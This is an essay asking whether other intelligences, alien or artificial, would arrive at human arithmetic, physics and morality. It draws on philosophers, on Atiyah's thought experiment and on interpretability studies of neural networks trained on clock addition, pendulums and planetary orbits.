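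Wittgenstein imagines a people who price timber by the area of ground it covers instead of by its volume. Suppose they sell eight cubes of wood, each a metre across. Stacked two by two by two, the cubes cover four square metres, but laid out flat they cover eight and cost twice as much. De Bruin admits that such a culture gets harder to imagine the longer we think about it. One difficulty is that someone would surely buy tall piles, lay them flat and sell them at a profit. These people have a different idea from ours of how much wood there is, but they still have our arithmetic, since they have to multiply length by width to work out the price.

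Wittgenstein also suggested that multiplication may have begun as part of a method of sharing out nuts. He didn't mean this as serious history, but it gives a better idea of what an intelligence without arithmetic would be like. It would have to never share, trade or store things in separate pieces, or at least not care about exact amounts. Few creatures that could build a radio would live this way, but some other intelligent creatures might.

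The linguist George Lakoff and the psychologist Rafael Núñez grounded this line of thought in psychology in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000). Human infants can tell two objects from three at a glance. Lakoff and Núñez argued that people build the rest of arithmetic on this ability by drawing on bodily experiences. We think of adding as putting two piles together, and also as taking more steps along a path. Zero fits naturally on the path as the starting point, whereas an empty pile hardly seems to be a pile. They concluded that the only mathematics we can know is a product of human brains and bodies.

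This may well be how people come to understand numbers, but other bodies wouldn't necessarily lead to other numbers. Three pebbles and two pebbles make five pebbles, and three steps followed by two more take us five steps from where we began. Collecting and walking are very different experiences, but they give the same sums. A creature that floated and never walked might be slower to think of zero, but if it collected things in piles, it would still find that three and two make five.

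The mathematician Carl DeVito takes a middle position. In *On the Universality of Human Mathematics*, he suggests that the natural numbers exist independently of us but that the rest of mathematics may exist only in our minds. His book *Science, Seti, and Mathematics* lists influences on the rest, including our large moon, our evolutionary history and our reliance on sight. DeVito still expects any species that can count to be able to follow our mathematics, because we can build all of it from the natural numbers. An alien might therefore be able to learn our geometry even if it never had a reason to invent it.

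### A mind with nothing to count

The mathematician Michael Atiyah doubted that every intelligence would have even the natural numbers. In *Creation v Discovery*, a 1995 book review in Times Higher Education, he imagined that intelligence had arisen in an enormous, solitary jellyfish deep in the Pacific. It would sense the motion, temperature and pressure of the water around it, all of which vary smoothly, and would never meet an individual object. Atiyah thought it would have nothing to count and so would have no natural numbers.

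Atiyah thought that people create mathematical concepts from experience but then discover how they are connected, so he did not conclude that arithmetic is arbitrary. Anyone who has the concept of number can set out fifteen objects in a rectangle and see that 3 × 5 equals 5 × 3. The jellyfish lacks the experience it would need to form that concept. In a later interview, *Did we invent number theory?*, Atiyah said that counting is itself an experience, which we have when we see one glass and then another.

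But the jellyfish would have some things to count, such as the contractions it makes as it swims. Two contractions followed by three make five. On Brouwer's view, noticing one contraction follow another would be enough to give it the idea of number. Even in smoothly flowing water, there are whole turns to count when something is caught in a whirlpool.

Atiyah could remove these by making the jellyfish drift motionless in still water, but then it would be hard to say what its intelligence consisted of. Minsky, who used "intelligence" to mean the ability to solve hard problems, argued that any creature has to divide its experience into things in order to learn. If a scene has fifty features, they can combine in about a quadrillion ways, and no two scenes will ever match in every respect. A creature that responded only to whole scenes would therefore never see the same thing twice, and could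 learn nothing from its past about its future. It has to pick out parts that recur, such as a current that brings food, and anything that recurs can be counted.

This makes it likely that an intelligent jellyfish could learn to count, but it is less clear whether it would. It has no companions to share with and no flock to look after, and it could judge whether it had enough food by how full it felt.

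### Is 1 a prime number?

Whyte grants that aliens may well have numbers but argues that their concepts could still differ from ours in ways that matter. The argument draws on what the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called open texture. He pointed out in 1945 that a clear concept may fail to settle a case that nobody foresaw. If a cat grew to a gigantic size or came back to life after dying, we could call it an extraordinary cat or a member of a new species. Our concept of a cat doesn't settle which, so we would have to decide. Open texture differs from vagueness, which causes trouble in everyday cases, such as whether a salmon-coloured shirt is pink or orange.

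Waismann thought that mathematical concepts were mostly free of open texture, but later philosophers have disagreed. Their favourite example is the polyhedron, a solid with flat faces. A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The same calculation gives 2 for pyramids and many other solids, but 0 for a picture frame. Mathematicians could say that the rule has exceptions or that a picture frame isn't a polyhedron. Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of mathematics, described in *Proofs and Refutations* how they argued about such cases for about a century, because the existing concept of a polyhedron didn't settle them.

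Whyte finds the same property in the concept of a prime number. Euclid defined a prime as a number "measured by an unit alone", which leaves it unclear whether 1 is prime. Mathematicians disagreed about this for a very long time, and the modern definition, which excludes 1 and includes 2, became universal only in the early twentieth century. They excluded 1 because it made an important theorem awkward to state, though nothing in Euclid's concept required them to. The theorem is that every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in exactly one way, apart from the order, so that 12 is 2 × 2 × 3. If 1 were prime, 12 would also be 1 × 2 × 2 × 3, 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 × 3, and so on.

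If people once had to decide what "prime" covered, aliens with a different history might have decided differently. The Arecibo message depends on recipients noticing that 1,679 is the product of two primes. This is true whether or not 1 counts as prime, so Whyte describes two imaginary planets where the definition would matter. Their inhabitants are like us except in the history of their mathematics.

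The mathematicians of Twin-Prime Earth took an early interest in pairs such as 11 and 13, or 17 and 19. They proved that such pairs never run out, and every engineer there learns the proof. They noticed only later that other numbers, such as 23, share some of the properties of these pairs, and they voted to keep the word "prime" for numbers that belong to a pair. On their definition 73 is prime, because it goes with 71, but 23 is not. A radio astronomer on Twin-Prime Earth could easily multiply 23 by 73 but would see nothing special about the answer, and might dismiss our message as noise.

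On the other planet, the World of Pure Imagination, mathematicians took up very general kinds of number early and call many more things prime than we do. One of these kinds, the Gaussian integers, includes multiples of *i*, the square root of −1. Among Gaussian integers, 23 is still prime, but 73 is not, because it equals (8 + 3*i*) × (8 − 3*i*). With so many kinds of prime to look for, the planet's astronomers would find prime factors everywhere and might ignore ours.

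Both planets probably have our concept of a prime. To distinguish the pair 11 and 13 from the pair 13 and 15, the Twin-Prime Earthlings had to notice that 15 breaks down into 3 × 5 while 11 and 13 don't break down at all. They were therefore already grouping numbers by whether they break down into smaller factors, which is our distinction between primes and other numbers. They would also need this distinction for simple factorisation. The number 2 doesn't belong to a twin-prime pair, so no even number is a product of twin primes. Anyone on Twin-Prime Earth who wanted to factorise 12 completely would have to use our concept under some other name. The World of Pure Imagination also has our primes, as one kind among many.

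The disagreement about 1 is even shallower. A mathematician who counts 1 as prime can translate any of our theorems about primes by writing "primes other than 1" where we write "primes". Whyte has shown that another species might use different words and find different numbers interesting, which is a problem for anyone who relies on primes to attract attention. But the facts about which numbers divide which stay the same in all three histories. Minsky would have predicted this, since he thought we can rename parts of arithmetic but can't alter them.

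### Networks trained only on sums

None of these writers could observe a nonhuman mind learning arithmetic. Since 2022, researchers have observed something similar by training small neural networks only on sums. They usually use modular addition, which is how we add hours on a clock, where 9 + 5 = 2 because five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to do addition on a clock with 113 hours. The network received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 5 comes after 4. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, it began to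 get nearly all the other sums right. Researchers call this late and sudden improvement grokking.

Nanda and colleagues examined the network's weights and found that it had arranged the numbers around circles and was adding them by rotation. On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 is a turn of 270 degrees and 5 is a turn of 150. Together they make 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock.

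The network doesn't store angles as such. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which give the position of a point on the circle, and combines them using a rule from school trigonometry:

cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

For 9 and 5 this comes to 0 × (−0.87) − (−1) × 0.5, which is 0.5, the cosine of 60 degrees. A similar rule gives the sine. The network then scores every possible answer by how close it lies to the resulting point. The right answer, 2, scores 1, but its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, which is close enough that it could cause mistakes. The network avoids them by using several circles with the numbers in different orders. Suppose each hour on a second circle is a turn of 150 degrees. If we add the scores from both circles, 2 gets a total of 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.

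The network with 113 numbers used five such circles. To test whether it relied on them, Nanda and colleagues removed the five corresponding patterns from its calculations, and its performance fell to the level of guessing. When they removed all the other patterns instead, its performance improved slightly.

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that other networks seemed to use a different method. They called the method above the clock and the new one the pizza. A pizza network also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between the two being added. For 9 and 5, at 270 and 150 degrees, the halfway point lies in the direction of 210 degrees. For 1 and 1, it lies in the opposite direction, at 30 degrees. All pairs that add up to 2, like these, have their halfway points on the line through 30 and 210 degrees, so the network can find the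 answer by working out which slice of the pizza the point is in. The method fails for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is the centre whatever their sum. This is true of 1 and 7, which add up to 8, and of 2 and 8, which add up to 10. In one network, a single circle gave the right answer for only 33 per cent of sums, while three circles together gave it for 91 per cent.

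Small changes in a network's design determined which method it used. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither. Only about a third of the one-layer networks that got every test sum right arranged the numbers in circles, by a rather strict measure, and among deeper networks the share was 6 to 12 per cent. Some of the others arranged the numbers along a line or a more complicated curve. These results are in some tension with *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026), which calls the circle a robust regularity across studies of modular addition. The circle is common, but how common depends on which networks researchers train and how perfect a circle they require.

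*On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the clock and the pizza are much more alike than they first appeared. The team downloaded a clock network and a pizza network that Zhong's group had trained. They grouped the units that used the same circle and studied each group as a whole instead of unit by unit. In both networks these groups formed the same flat disc, the shape that results from adding two points on a circle. Hundreds of newly trained networks gave consistent results, and the team concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but doesn't arise naturally in practice. A network that received its two numbers side by side, instead of combined, formed a doughnut, and the disc is a flattened version of that shape.

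*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) proposes that all these networks carry out a rough version of a very old human method, the Chinese remainder theorem. To add 9 and 5 on a 12-hour clock this way, we divide each number by 3 and by 4 and keep only the remainders. Nine leaves 0 and 1, and five leaves 2 and 1. Adding these gives 2 and 2, and the only hour that leaves 2 in both cases is 2 o'clock. Each circle in a network does something similar but less exact, narrowing the answer to a group of candidates, and only the right answer belongs to every group.

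### Do networks always find the same method?

The solution for modular addition might not carry over to other tasks. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, tested this with seven groups. In mathematics, a group is a set of operations that we can combine and undo without leaving the set. The turns of a clock's hand form a group, and so do the 120 ways to shuffle five cards. The seven groups were two clocks, two sets of rotations and reflections of a polygon, and three sets of shuffles. For each group, they trained two types of network, four times each, to predict the result of doing two operations in a row.

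"A Toy Model of Universality" distinguishes two claims. Strong universality holds that networks trained in similar ways end up with the same internal parts, and weak universality holds only that their parts all come from one family. The results supported the weak claim. Every network appeared to turn each operation into a small table of numbers, so that multiplying two tables gave the table for the combined operation. But most groups of operations have several possible sets of tables, and networks that differed only in their random starting weights learned different ones. In 50 runs on the shuffles of five cards, many networks learned a set that records whether a shuffle takes an odd or an even number of swaps, but the other sets they learned varied, as did the number of sets.

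Even the weak result is in dispute. McCracken and colleagues report that Stander and colleagues examined networks trained on shuffles under identical conditions and found a different method, which sorts the shuffles into families. McCracken's team believes its own proposal covers this method too, since grouping numbers by their remainders is a way of sorting them into families. The networks look more alike when researchers describe them more abstractly, so the disagreement is partly about how much detail to count.

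Multiplication seemed to be another exception, since earlier researchers had found no tidy pattern in networks that multiply on a clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that they were looking for the pattern that suits addition. The network uses logarithms to turn multiplication into addition, as humans have done for centuries. On a 7-hour clock, for example, 3² is 2, 3³ is 6 and 3⁵ is 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we add the exponents 2 and 3 to get 3⁵, which is 5. Multiplying directly gives the same answer, since 12 is 5 more than 7. Once the network has the exponents, it can add them by rotation as before.

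These networks were trained on no textbooks, yet strikingly they came to rely on rotation and logarithms. They also passed a version of Goodman's test. Countless rules fit 30 per cent of the sums on a 113-hour clock and differ on the rest, just as green and grue differ after a certain date, and the network learned the rule we would choose. It did so only because training steadily pushed its weights to stay small, so a preference for simple solutions may be part of the explanation.

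But the researchers chose the task and supplied the correct answers, so the networks only had to find a method for clock addition. They also learned less than a child does. Clock addition doesn't require working out whether 5 is more than 4, and the question makes little sense on a clock, where 1 comes after 12. The networks also can't go on to 114. The experiments are good evidence that a system that needs to add will find methods humans would recognise, but they leave open Atiyah's question of why it would need to add.

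### What do the AI proofs of 2026 show?

In 2026 AI systems solved famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. These systems are far more capable than a network that does clock arithmetic, but they are weaker evidence of which concepts a mind would reach on its own, because they had learned from an enormous amount of human mathematics. They learned the concept of a prime number from people, as students do. Humans also posed the problems, and any proof of a statement about primes has to deal with primes.

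The steps in the middle of a proof could be more informative. Mathematicians sometimes solve a problem with a concept that nobody had when the problem was posed. In the nineteenth century, Évariste Galois studied the ways of shuffling an equation's solutions to find out which equations a formula can solve, and this led to the concept of a group. If an AI system's proof depended on a comparable invention, we could ask whether human mathematicians found it natural once they saw it. A proof that used only existing human concepts would show that they were good enough for the problem, though other concepts might have worked as well.

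We can't tell which of these happened just from knowing that a system solved a problem, so someone has to read the proof. Computer-checked proofs should make this easier, because the checking program requires a definition of every term. Researchers could list the definitions that appear in no earlier human work and set aside those that merely abbreviate something familiar. Even a new concept would come from a system that learned from human mathematics, so it would be better evidence of what human mathematics leads to than of what any intelligence would think of.

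To learn whether intelligences develop the same concepts independently, we need systems that haven't studied human work. DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, starting with only the rules. According to Nanda and colleagues, a study by McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero quickly acquired many human chess concepts and reinvented much of what humans know about openings. But people had still given it the rules of a human game. A comparable experiment for arithmetic would give a system no sums, only a practical problem such as making a store of food last through a winter. Researchers could then look inside the system for anything that works like a number.

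## Would any intelligence have our physics?

A creature that shared our arithmetic could still use it to describe nature in a way we wouldn't recognise. But physics has one advantage over arithmetic as common ground, because every creature is subject to it. Atiyah's jellyfish might never need to count, but it would sink or float for the same reasons as a submarine. Astronomers find the same pattern of spectral lines in the light of distant galaxies as in the light of glowing hydrogen in a laboratory, only shifted towards the red. Lemarchand (2006), in *Counting on Beauty*, writes that all of modern astrophysics assumes that the laws of physics are the same at every place and time. Anyone who builds a transmitter must have mastered some of those laws, so Lemarchand expects their thinking to match ours well enough for us to understand it.

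The philosopher Nicholas Rescher called this the "one world, one science" argument and thought it was mistaken.

### Laws, predictions and quantities

Two minds could have the same physics in the sense that they make the same predictions, or in the sense that they use the same quantities to make them. Being subject to the same laws isn't enough, since that is true of everything, including stones. Babylonian astronomers predicted eclipses long before anyone had a theory of gravity, because they had worked out from their records that eclipses tend to recur after about 18 years and 11 days. Newton made his predictions using mass and force, and later physicists added energy and fields. A litre of water and a one-kilogram lump of lead have the same mass, though they have little else in common.

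A working transmitter shows that its builders could predict roughly what their equipment would do. It doesn't show which quantities they used.

### Rescher's case against a universal science

In "Extraterrestrial Science" (1985), Rescher argued that alien science would probably differ from ours in its mathematics, interests and concepts. Creatures in a soupy sea with no solid objects might compare sizes without measuring them, and their geometry might be about how flexible shapes connect rather than lengths and angles. Creatures on a planet without lightning or magnetic rocks might have no reason to study electricity and magnetism. Even if aliens studied the same things as us, they might classify and explain them differently. Rescher saw science as the result of an interaction between nature and those who investigate it, and aliens would have different bodies, senses and needs.

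In *A philosophy of first contact*, Simons (2021) quotes the physicist and novelist Gregory Benford, who imagined sea creatures that know nothing of fire or crystals but find the behaviour of flowing liquids as obvious as we find gravity. In a letter to Physics Today, Keaton described beings so small that they see light one photon (the smallest unit of light) at a time. Everything they notice happens in sudden jumps, so they don't think of time as flowing smoothly, and they base their science on whole numbers.

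Different interests are the least troubling of Rescher's three differences. If the sea creatures know more about currents and less about combustion, their knowledge can differ from ours without contradicting it. Different starting points may also matter less as a science grows. Humans began with smooth motion and later had to accept quantum jumps. Keaton's beings might start with random jumps and discover smooth motion, since enough random jumps average out to something smooth. Different concepts are a more serious obstacle, because two species could study the same falling stone for centuries without using each other's quantities.

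### Whiteson and Warner's extra factors

Daniel Whiteson, a particle physicist, and Andy Warner, a cartoonist, argue both sides of the question in a 2025 book. They start from the Drake equation, which multiplies factors such as the share of stars with planets to estimate how many civilisations we might detect. In The Planetary Society's interview about the book, *Do Aliens Speak Physics?* (2025), they describe four extra factors: the share of civilisations that do science, the share we could communicate with, the share that ask questions like ours and the share that reach similar answers. If each were a half, only one civilisation in sixteen could talk physics with us.

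The first factor is less certain than it looks. *What If Aliens Don't Actually Do Science?*, an extract from Whiteson and Warner's book, points out that people made excellent swords and bread for thousands of years without knowing why their methods worked. Aliens might likewise have machines that they can't explain and feel no need to explain. Whiteson and Warner admit that understanding speeds up invention, and this probably matters more for radios than for bread. A baker who gets the recipe slightly wrong can still eat the result and improve the next loaf, but most wrong arrangements of wire do nothing. Heinrich Hertz looked for radio waves in the 1880s because James Clerk Maxwell's equations implied that they existed.

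Whiteson told Gayoung Lee of Gizmodo that everything physicists study is emergent, meaning it is a large-scale pattern arising from something smaller. We can calculate a planet's path, for example, without knowing what any of its atoms is doing. Aliens will notice planets and particles as we do if this simplicity is a feature of the universe, but they may notice something else if it comes from our habit of picking out patterns that interest us. The first explanation seems much more likely, at least for planets, because the jostling of their atoms cancels out whether or not anyone is interested, and no creature could follow the Earth's roughly 10⁵⁰ atoms one by one.

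Whiteson also thinks the order of discoveries may have shaped our theories. Physicists have struggled for about a century to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. If somebody had discovered radioactivity a hundred years earlier, Einstein might have grown up with quantum ideas and built them into his theory from the start. In *Do aliens do physics?*, Whiteson (2026) suggests that aliens might understand even time and causality differently.

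### Lem's ocean

The Polish novelist Stanisław Lem was more pessimistic. In *His Master's Voice*, as Simons recounts, scientists receive a signal from space and never find out what it means, or even whether it is a message. The narrator blames "the myth of our cognitive universality", the belief that humans are ready to understand any information. In *Solaris*, scientists study a planet whose ocean seems to be alive. The ocean alters the instruments they lower into it, but never responds the same way twice. An academic discipline grows up around the ocean without reaching any undisputed conclusions.

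Some people involved in the search for alien signals had similar doubts. Lev Gindilis expected human and alien engineers to choose the same wavelengths. But he also raised the possibility of "nonintersecting systems of knowledge", according to *Xenology*, a book on extraterrestrial life.

Stanisław Lem's novel *Solaris* illustrates the difference between understanding an alien and sharing its physics. The planet Solaris circles two suns, and its orbit should be unstable, but its living ocean somehow keeps it steady. The ocean must therefore respond very precisely to the pull of both suns, though nobody can tell whether it uses concepts like mass or force to do so. Because Lem invented the ocean, the novel isn't evidence of how likely any of this is.

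Simons thinks Lem went too far, because scientists have met baffling phenomena before and learned what to ask about them. In 1820, Hans Christian Ørsted found that an electric current moves a compass needle. According to the historian Friedrich Steinle, whom Simons cites, researchers at first had no language for stating such results in general terms. André-Marie Ampère and Michael Faraday had to develop one through long series of experiments. Simons concludes that a common framework takes work and that nobody can know in advance whether the work will succeed. The example shows that minds without the concept of a magnetic field can acquire it, but not that every intelligent species would.

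### Equations that outlive their vocabulary

Structural realists, a group of philosophers of science, reply to Rescher and Lem that although scientists keep changing their minds about what the world contains, the mathematical structure of successful theories survives. Their favourite example is light. In the 1820s Augustin-Jean Fresnel calculated how much light glass reflects at each angle by assuming that light is a vibration in an elastic substance that fills all space. Physicists later stopped believing in this substance, but Maxwell's theory of electric and magnetic fields leads to the same equations.

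The concept of mass gives a similar result. Lemarchand mentions that, on Thomas Kuhn's view, Newton's and Einstein's theories use the word "mass" for different concepts. In Newton's theory, heating a sealed box of gas leaves its mass unchanged, while in Einstein's it adds a tiny amount. Newton defined momentum as mass times velocity, and Einstein's theory multiplies this by 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²), where *v* is the object's speed and *c* is the speed of light. At 30 kilometres a second, the speed at which the Earth circles the Sun, this factor exceeds 1 by only five parts in a billion. People who disagree about what mass is will therefore still predict almost the same path for a planet.

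Sometimes we can replace every quantity in a description without losing any information. Suppose the Earth and Mars circle the Sun at steady speeds, and Mars's circle is about one and a half times as wide as the Earth's. We can describe them by two angles measured at the Sun, one for each planet. In 30 days the Earth's angle grows by about 30 degrees and Mars's by about 16. We can also use two angles measured at the Earth, the direction of the Sun and the direction of Mars. If we start when the Earth is directly between the Sun and Mars, then 30 days later Mars appears about 8 degrees behind where it was against the stars, because the Earth has overtaken it. After 60 days it is only about 5 degrees behind, because it has begun to move forwards again.

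Either pair of angles can be calculated from the other. The direction from the Sun to the Earth is always opposite the direction from the Earth to the Sun. And because the Earth is inside Mars's orbit, a line from the Earth towards Mars crosses that orbit only once, at Mars's position. Astronomers who used different pairs would predict the same night sky, and a structural realist could say they had the same theory in different words. But the theory is much easier to state with the Sun-centred angles, which grow by a fixed amount every day. Someone who used only the Earth-centred angles would need a rule that makes Mars slow down, reverse and speed up again.

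This is a good reason to think we could translate an alien theory that described the same phenomena as ours, but a weaker reason to expect aliens to have such a theory. Maxwell and Einstein had both studied the physics they replaced, and nobody would have accepted their theories if they had failed to reproduce its successes. The survival of Fresnel's equations within one tradition doesn't show whether a separate tradition would have found them.

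### A network that put the Sun in the middle

Neural networks come closer to a separate tradition, because researchers can give them measurements and withhold the theory. *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks* (Iten, Metger and colleagues, 2018) describes SciNet, a network that copies how a physicist summarises an experiment. One half compresses the observations into a few numbers. The other half receives these numbers and a question, such as where a pendulum will be in five seconds. It has to answer without access to the observations, so the numbers must contain everything that matters for the answer.

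To test SciNet on planetary motion, the team simulated 3,665 weekly observations of the Sun and Mars as seen from the Earth, covering the lifetime of Copernicus. SciNet received the two Earth-centred angles for one week, compressed them into two numbers and had to predict the angles for later weeks. The team never gave it angles measured from the Sun, but after training, each of its two numbers was a combination of the Sun-centred angles of the Earth and Mars. *Physicist's Journeys Through the AI World* (2019), a review of such work, reports that SciNet's predictions were off by less than 0.4 per cent.

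SciNet had a large hint when it appeared to repeat Copernicus's discovery, because the team allowed its two numbers to change only by a fixed amount each week. The Sun-centred angles change in this way but the Earth-centred ones don't, so SciNet could hardly have succeeded with the Earth-centred angles. The hint also explains why it found combinations of the two Sun-centred angles instead of the angles themselves, because if two angles grow steadily, so does their sum. *Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) describes a second method that found such combinations and also assumes that the hidden quantities change steadily. Iten and colleagues stress that what makes a representation good is the researcher's choice, not a property of the physical system.

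In their other tests, they required only that the networks store as few numbers as possible, or numbers that vary independently of one another. One network received 50 positions of a pendulum slowly coming to rest and could store three numbers. It used only two, for how often the pendulum swung and how quickly the swings died away. To predict the result of a collision between two particles, another network stored their total angular momentum, a measure of rotation that stays the same through the collision. SciNet needed two numbers for a qubit, the simplest quantum system, and six for a pair of qubits, which matches quantum theory.

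These results are more impressive than the one about Mars, because many minds would benefit from a short summary whose parts don't overlap. Even here, though, the team made the pendulum's frequency and damping easier for SciNet to separate by varying them independently in the training examples.

### What are the natural variables of a pendulum?

In *Discovering State Variables Hidden in Experimental Data*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2021) gave their networks only video recordings of nine systems, including several pendulums, a lava lamp, a flame and one of the inflatable figures that wave outside car dealerships. Each frame contained 49,152 numbers, three for every pixel. But we can describe a simple pendulum completely with two numbers, its angle and how fast the angle is changing. The team wanted a program that could find such a short list from the pixels without any knowledge of physics.

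The researchers first trained a network to predict the next two frames from the previous two (a single frame doesn't show which way anything is moving). Then they estimated how many independent quantities the network's representations contained by measuring how quickly the number of neighbours around each one grew with distance. Doubling the distance takes in twice as many neighbours on a line, four times as many on a surface, and eight times as many in three dimensions. Finally, a second network compressed the representations into the estimated number of variables.

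A double pendulum, in which one arm hangs from the end of another, has four variables, an angle and a speed for each arm. The program's estimate was 4.7, SciTechDaily reports. Chen and colleagues rounded their estimates to the nearest even number because positions and speeds come in pairs, so the final count relied partly on human physics. The count also seems to depend on the details of the method. *Aligning AI-driven discovery with human intuition* (2024) compared Chen's method with a newer one. For the double pendulum, the older method gave 3.5 and the newer one 4.02. For an elastic pendulum, which has six variables, they gave 4.5 and 6.00.

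The variables were often unfamiliar. Hod Lipson, who took part in the study, told ScienceAlert that the program found the same number of variables each time it restarted, but the variables were different. He took this to mean that the universe can be described in alternative ways, and connected it with the question of whether aliens would have our laws of physics.

The new variables still contained the familiar quantities in scrambled form. Chen and colleagues trained a small network to convert them back, and it recovered the angle of a simple pendulum to within about 6 degrees and the angles of a double pendulum to within about 10. The strange variables therefore look more like another set of angles for Mars than like a rival physics. Some of the strangeness also came from the method, which required enough variables but didn't require them to be convenient. *Automated Discovery of Operable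 Dynamics from Videos* (2024) describes these variables as highly disorganised, and reports much tidier ones when they were also required to change smoothly. An animal that had to catch a swinging branch would have a practical reason to prefer the tidier variables.

There may also be fewer good alternatives than there seem to be. Chen and colleagues suggest that we could describe a pendulum by its kinetic and potential energy instead of its angle and speed. The two energies give its speed and height, but not which side it is on or whether it is rising or falling, so they aren't enough to predict where it will be a moment later.

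### Predicting orbits without gravity

A network can also make excellent predictions without anything that resembles our laws. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer with 109 million weights on ten million simulated sequences of planets circling their suns. It learned to predict each planet's next position in the way that a language model learns to predict the next word. On solar systems that weren't in its training data, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999. (R² is a score that equals 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average.)

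Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the network had come to rely on Newton's law of gravitation. The law says that the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

*m*₁*m*₂ / *r*²

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are their masses and *r* is the distance between them. The team showed the network some examples of the correct force and trained it a little further to predict the rest. This should have been easy if it already represented orbits in terms of masses and distances, but its predictions were poor. A program that searches for formulas then looked for the law that best fitted them. It found a different law in each of five samples of solar systems, and none of them made sense. In one, the force depended on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. When the team repeated the exercise with a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, the program found Newton's law every time.

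The test was harsh in one respect, because the positions contained almost no information about the planet's mass, which appears in Newton's law. A planet much lighter than its sun follows the same path whatever its mass, just as a hammer and a feather fall together on the Moon. But the positions did contain the distances, and three of the five formulas left distance out.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They took a network that had learned to predict legal moves and trained it to reconstruct the board. It often got the board wrong, but its wrong boards tended to allow the same moves as the right ones. The network seems to have grouped positions by which moves were legal next, which was all its original training had required.

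*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the failure with orbits to how the network received its data. Vafa's team had divided each axis of space into 7,000 strips and given each strip an arbitrary symbol, so the symbols didn't indicate which strips were close together. After training, the network's map of space was still rough, and a probe could recover the coordinates with an R² of only 0.86. A system that can't judge distances accurately has little chance of discovering how gravity depends on them.

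Liu and colleagues gave their own networks ordinary coordinates and added random noise during training so that the networks learned to cope with small errors. They used simpler simulations that left out the planet's mass, so force amounted to acceleration. What the networks learned depended on how many past positions they could use. When a network could use 100 positions, probes recovered the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. When it could use only the last two, the R² was about 0.999 for the force and 0.9 for the ellipse. The team call the network that used 100 positions Keplerian, after Johannes Kepler, who described orbits as ellipses before Newton explained them by a force.

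It is easy to see why two positions lead to something like a force. If the time between observations is a short interval Δ*t*, then

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δ*t*)²

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line at the same speed, and the last term bends the path towards the sun. The network can get the straight line directly from the two positions, so it only has to learn the bend. With a hundred positions, it can fit a curve to the whole path and extend it. This gave better long-range predictions because errors in single positions mattered less.

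So the same type of network, trained on the same orbits, can learn either Kepler's quantities or Newton's, depending on its memory. A species with long written records of the sky might be content to describe orbits as ellipses for a very long time. Liu and colleagues speculate that a Newtonian network would perform better in situations unlike its training. They also point out that a probe detects only the quantities researchers think to look for, so a network might be using others that nobody has considered.

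### Which physical concepts are hard to avoid?

Distance and duration seem the hardest concepts to do without. Vafa's network could predict orbits even though it represented space poorly, but it couldn't get from those predictions to a general law. Nobody can tune a transmitter without controlling a length or a frequency. Any mind that wants to predict a double pendulum also needs at least four numbers, however it interprets them.

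Quantities that stay the same while other things change are nearly as hard to avoid, because they save so much calculation. SciNet came to use angular momentum because it made a collision easier to predict. Energy is another of these quantities, and any species that burns fuel or stores food has a practical reason to keep track of something like it.

Whether a creature has the concept of mass depends more on how it lives. One that only watched the sky could predict the planets' motions without thinking about how heavy they were. One that throws, carries or builds things would soon notice that some objects are harder to move than others. Freudenthal planned to use this difference to introduce mass in Lincos. Creatures that build radios would almost certainly belong to the second group.

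Force is easier to give up. The Keplerian network worked without an accurate version of it, and human physicists can do without it too. In the eighteenth century Joseph-Louis Lagrange rewrote Newton's mechanics in terms of energies, and students today learn to solve problems this way without mentioning force. Even a species that uses radio might not need fields. John Wheeler and Richard Feynman showed in the 1940s that electromagnetism can be described as charges acting on one another across space and time, with no field in between. Most physicists find fields more convenient. Aliens who preferred to work without them might need time to understand our textbooks, but they could check our predictions with their own equipment.

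## Would any intelligence have our morality?

Charles Darwin suggested in *The Descent of Man* (1871) that if people grew up under the same conditions as hive bees, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers". Mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering. Real worker bees kill their brothers, the drones, and queens kill daughters who might replace them. Creatures that doubted our physics could check it with their own instruments, but it is hard to think of one that would show people raised like bees that they were wrong about their duties.

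Darwin expected intelligent social animals to have a conscience. Such animals have lasting instincts to stay with others and help them, and strong urges that soon pass. Swallows sometimes migrate while their chicks are still in the nest, leaving them to starve. Darwin thought a swallow with a good memory would keep picturing its chicks once the urge to travel had gone, and feel remorse. If swallows could talk, they would also blame one another. But the lasting instincts could be for almost anything that had helped the species survive. Darwin compared the moral sense to the sense of beauty, which leads different animals to admire very different things.

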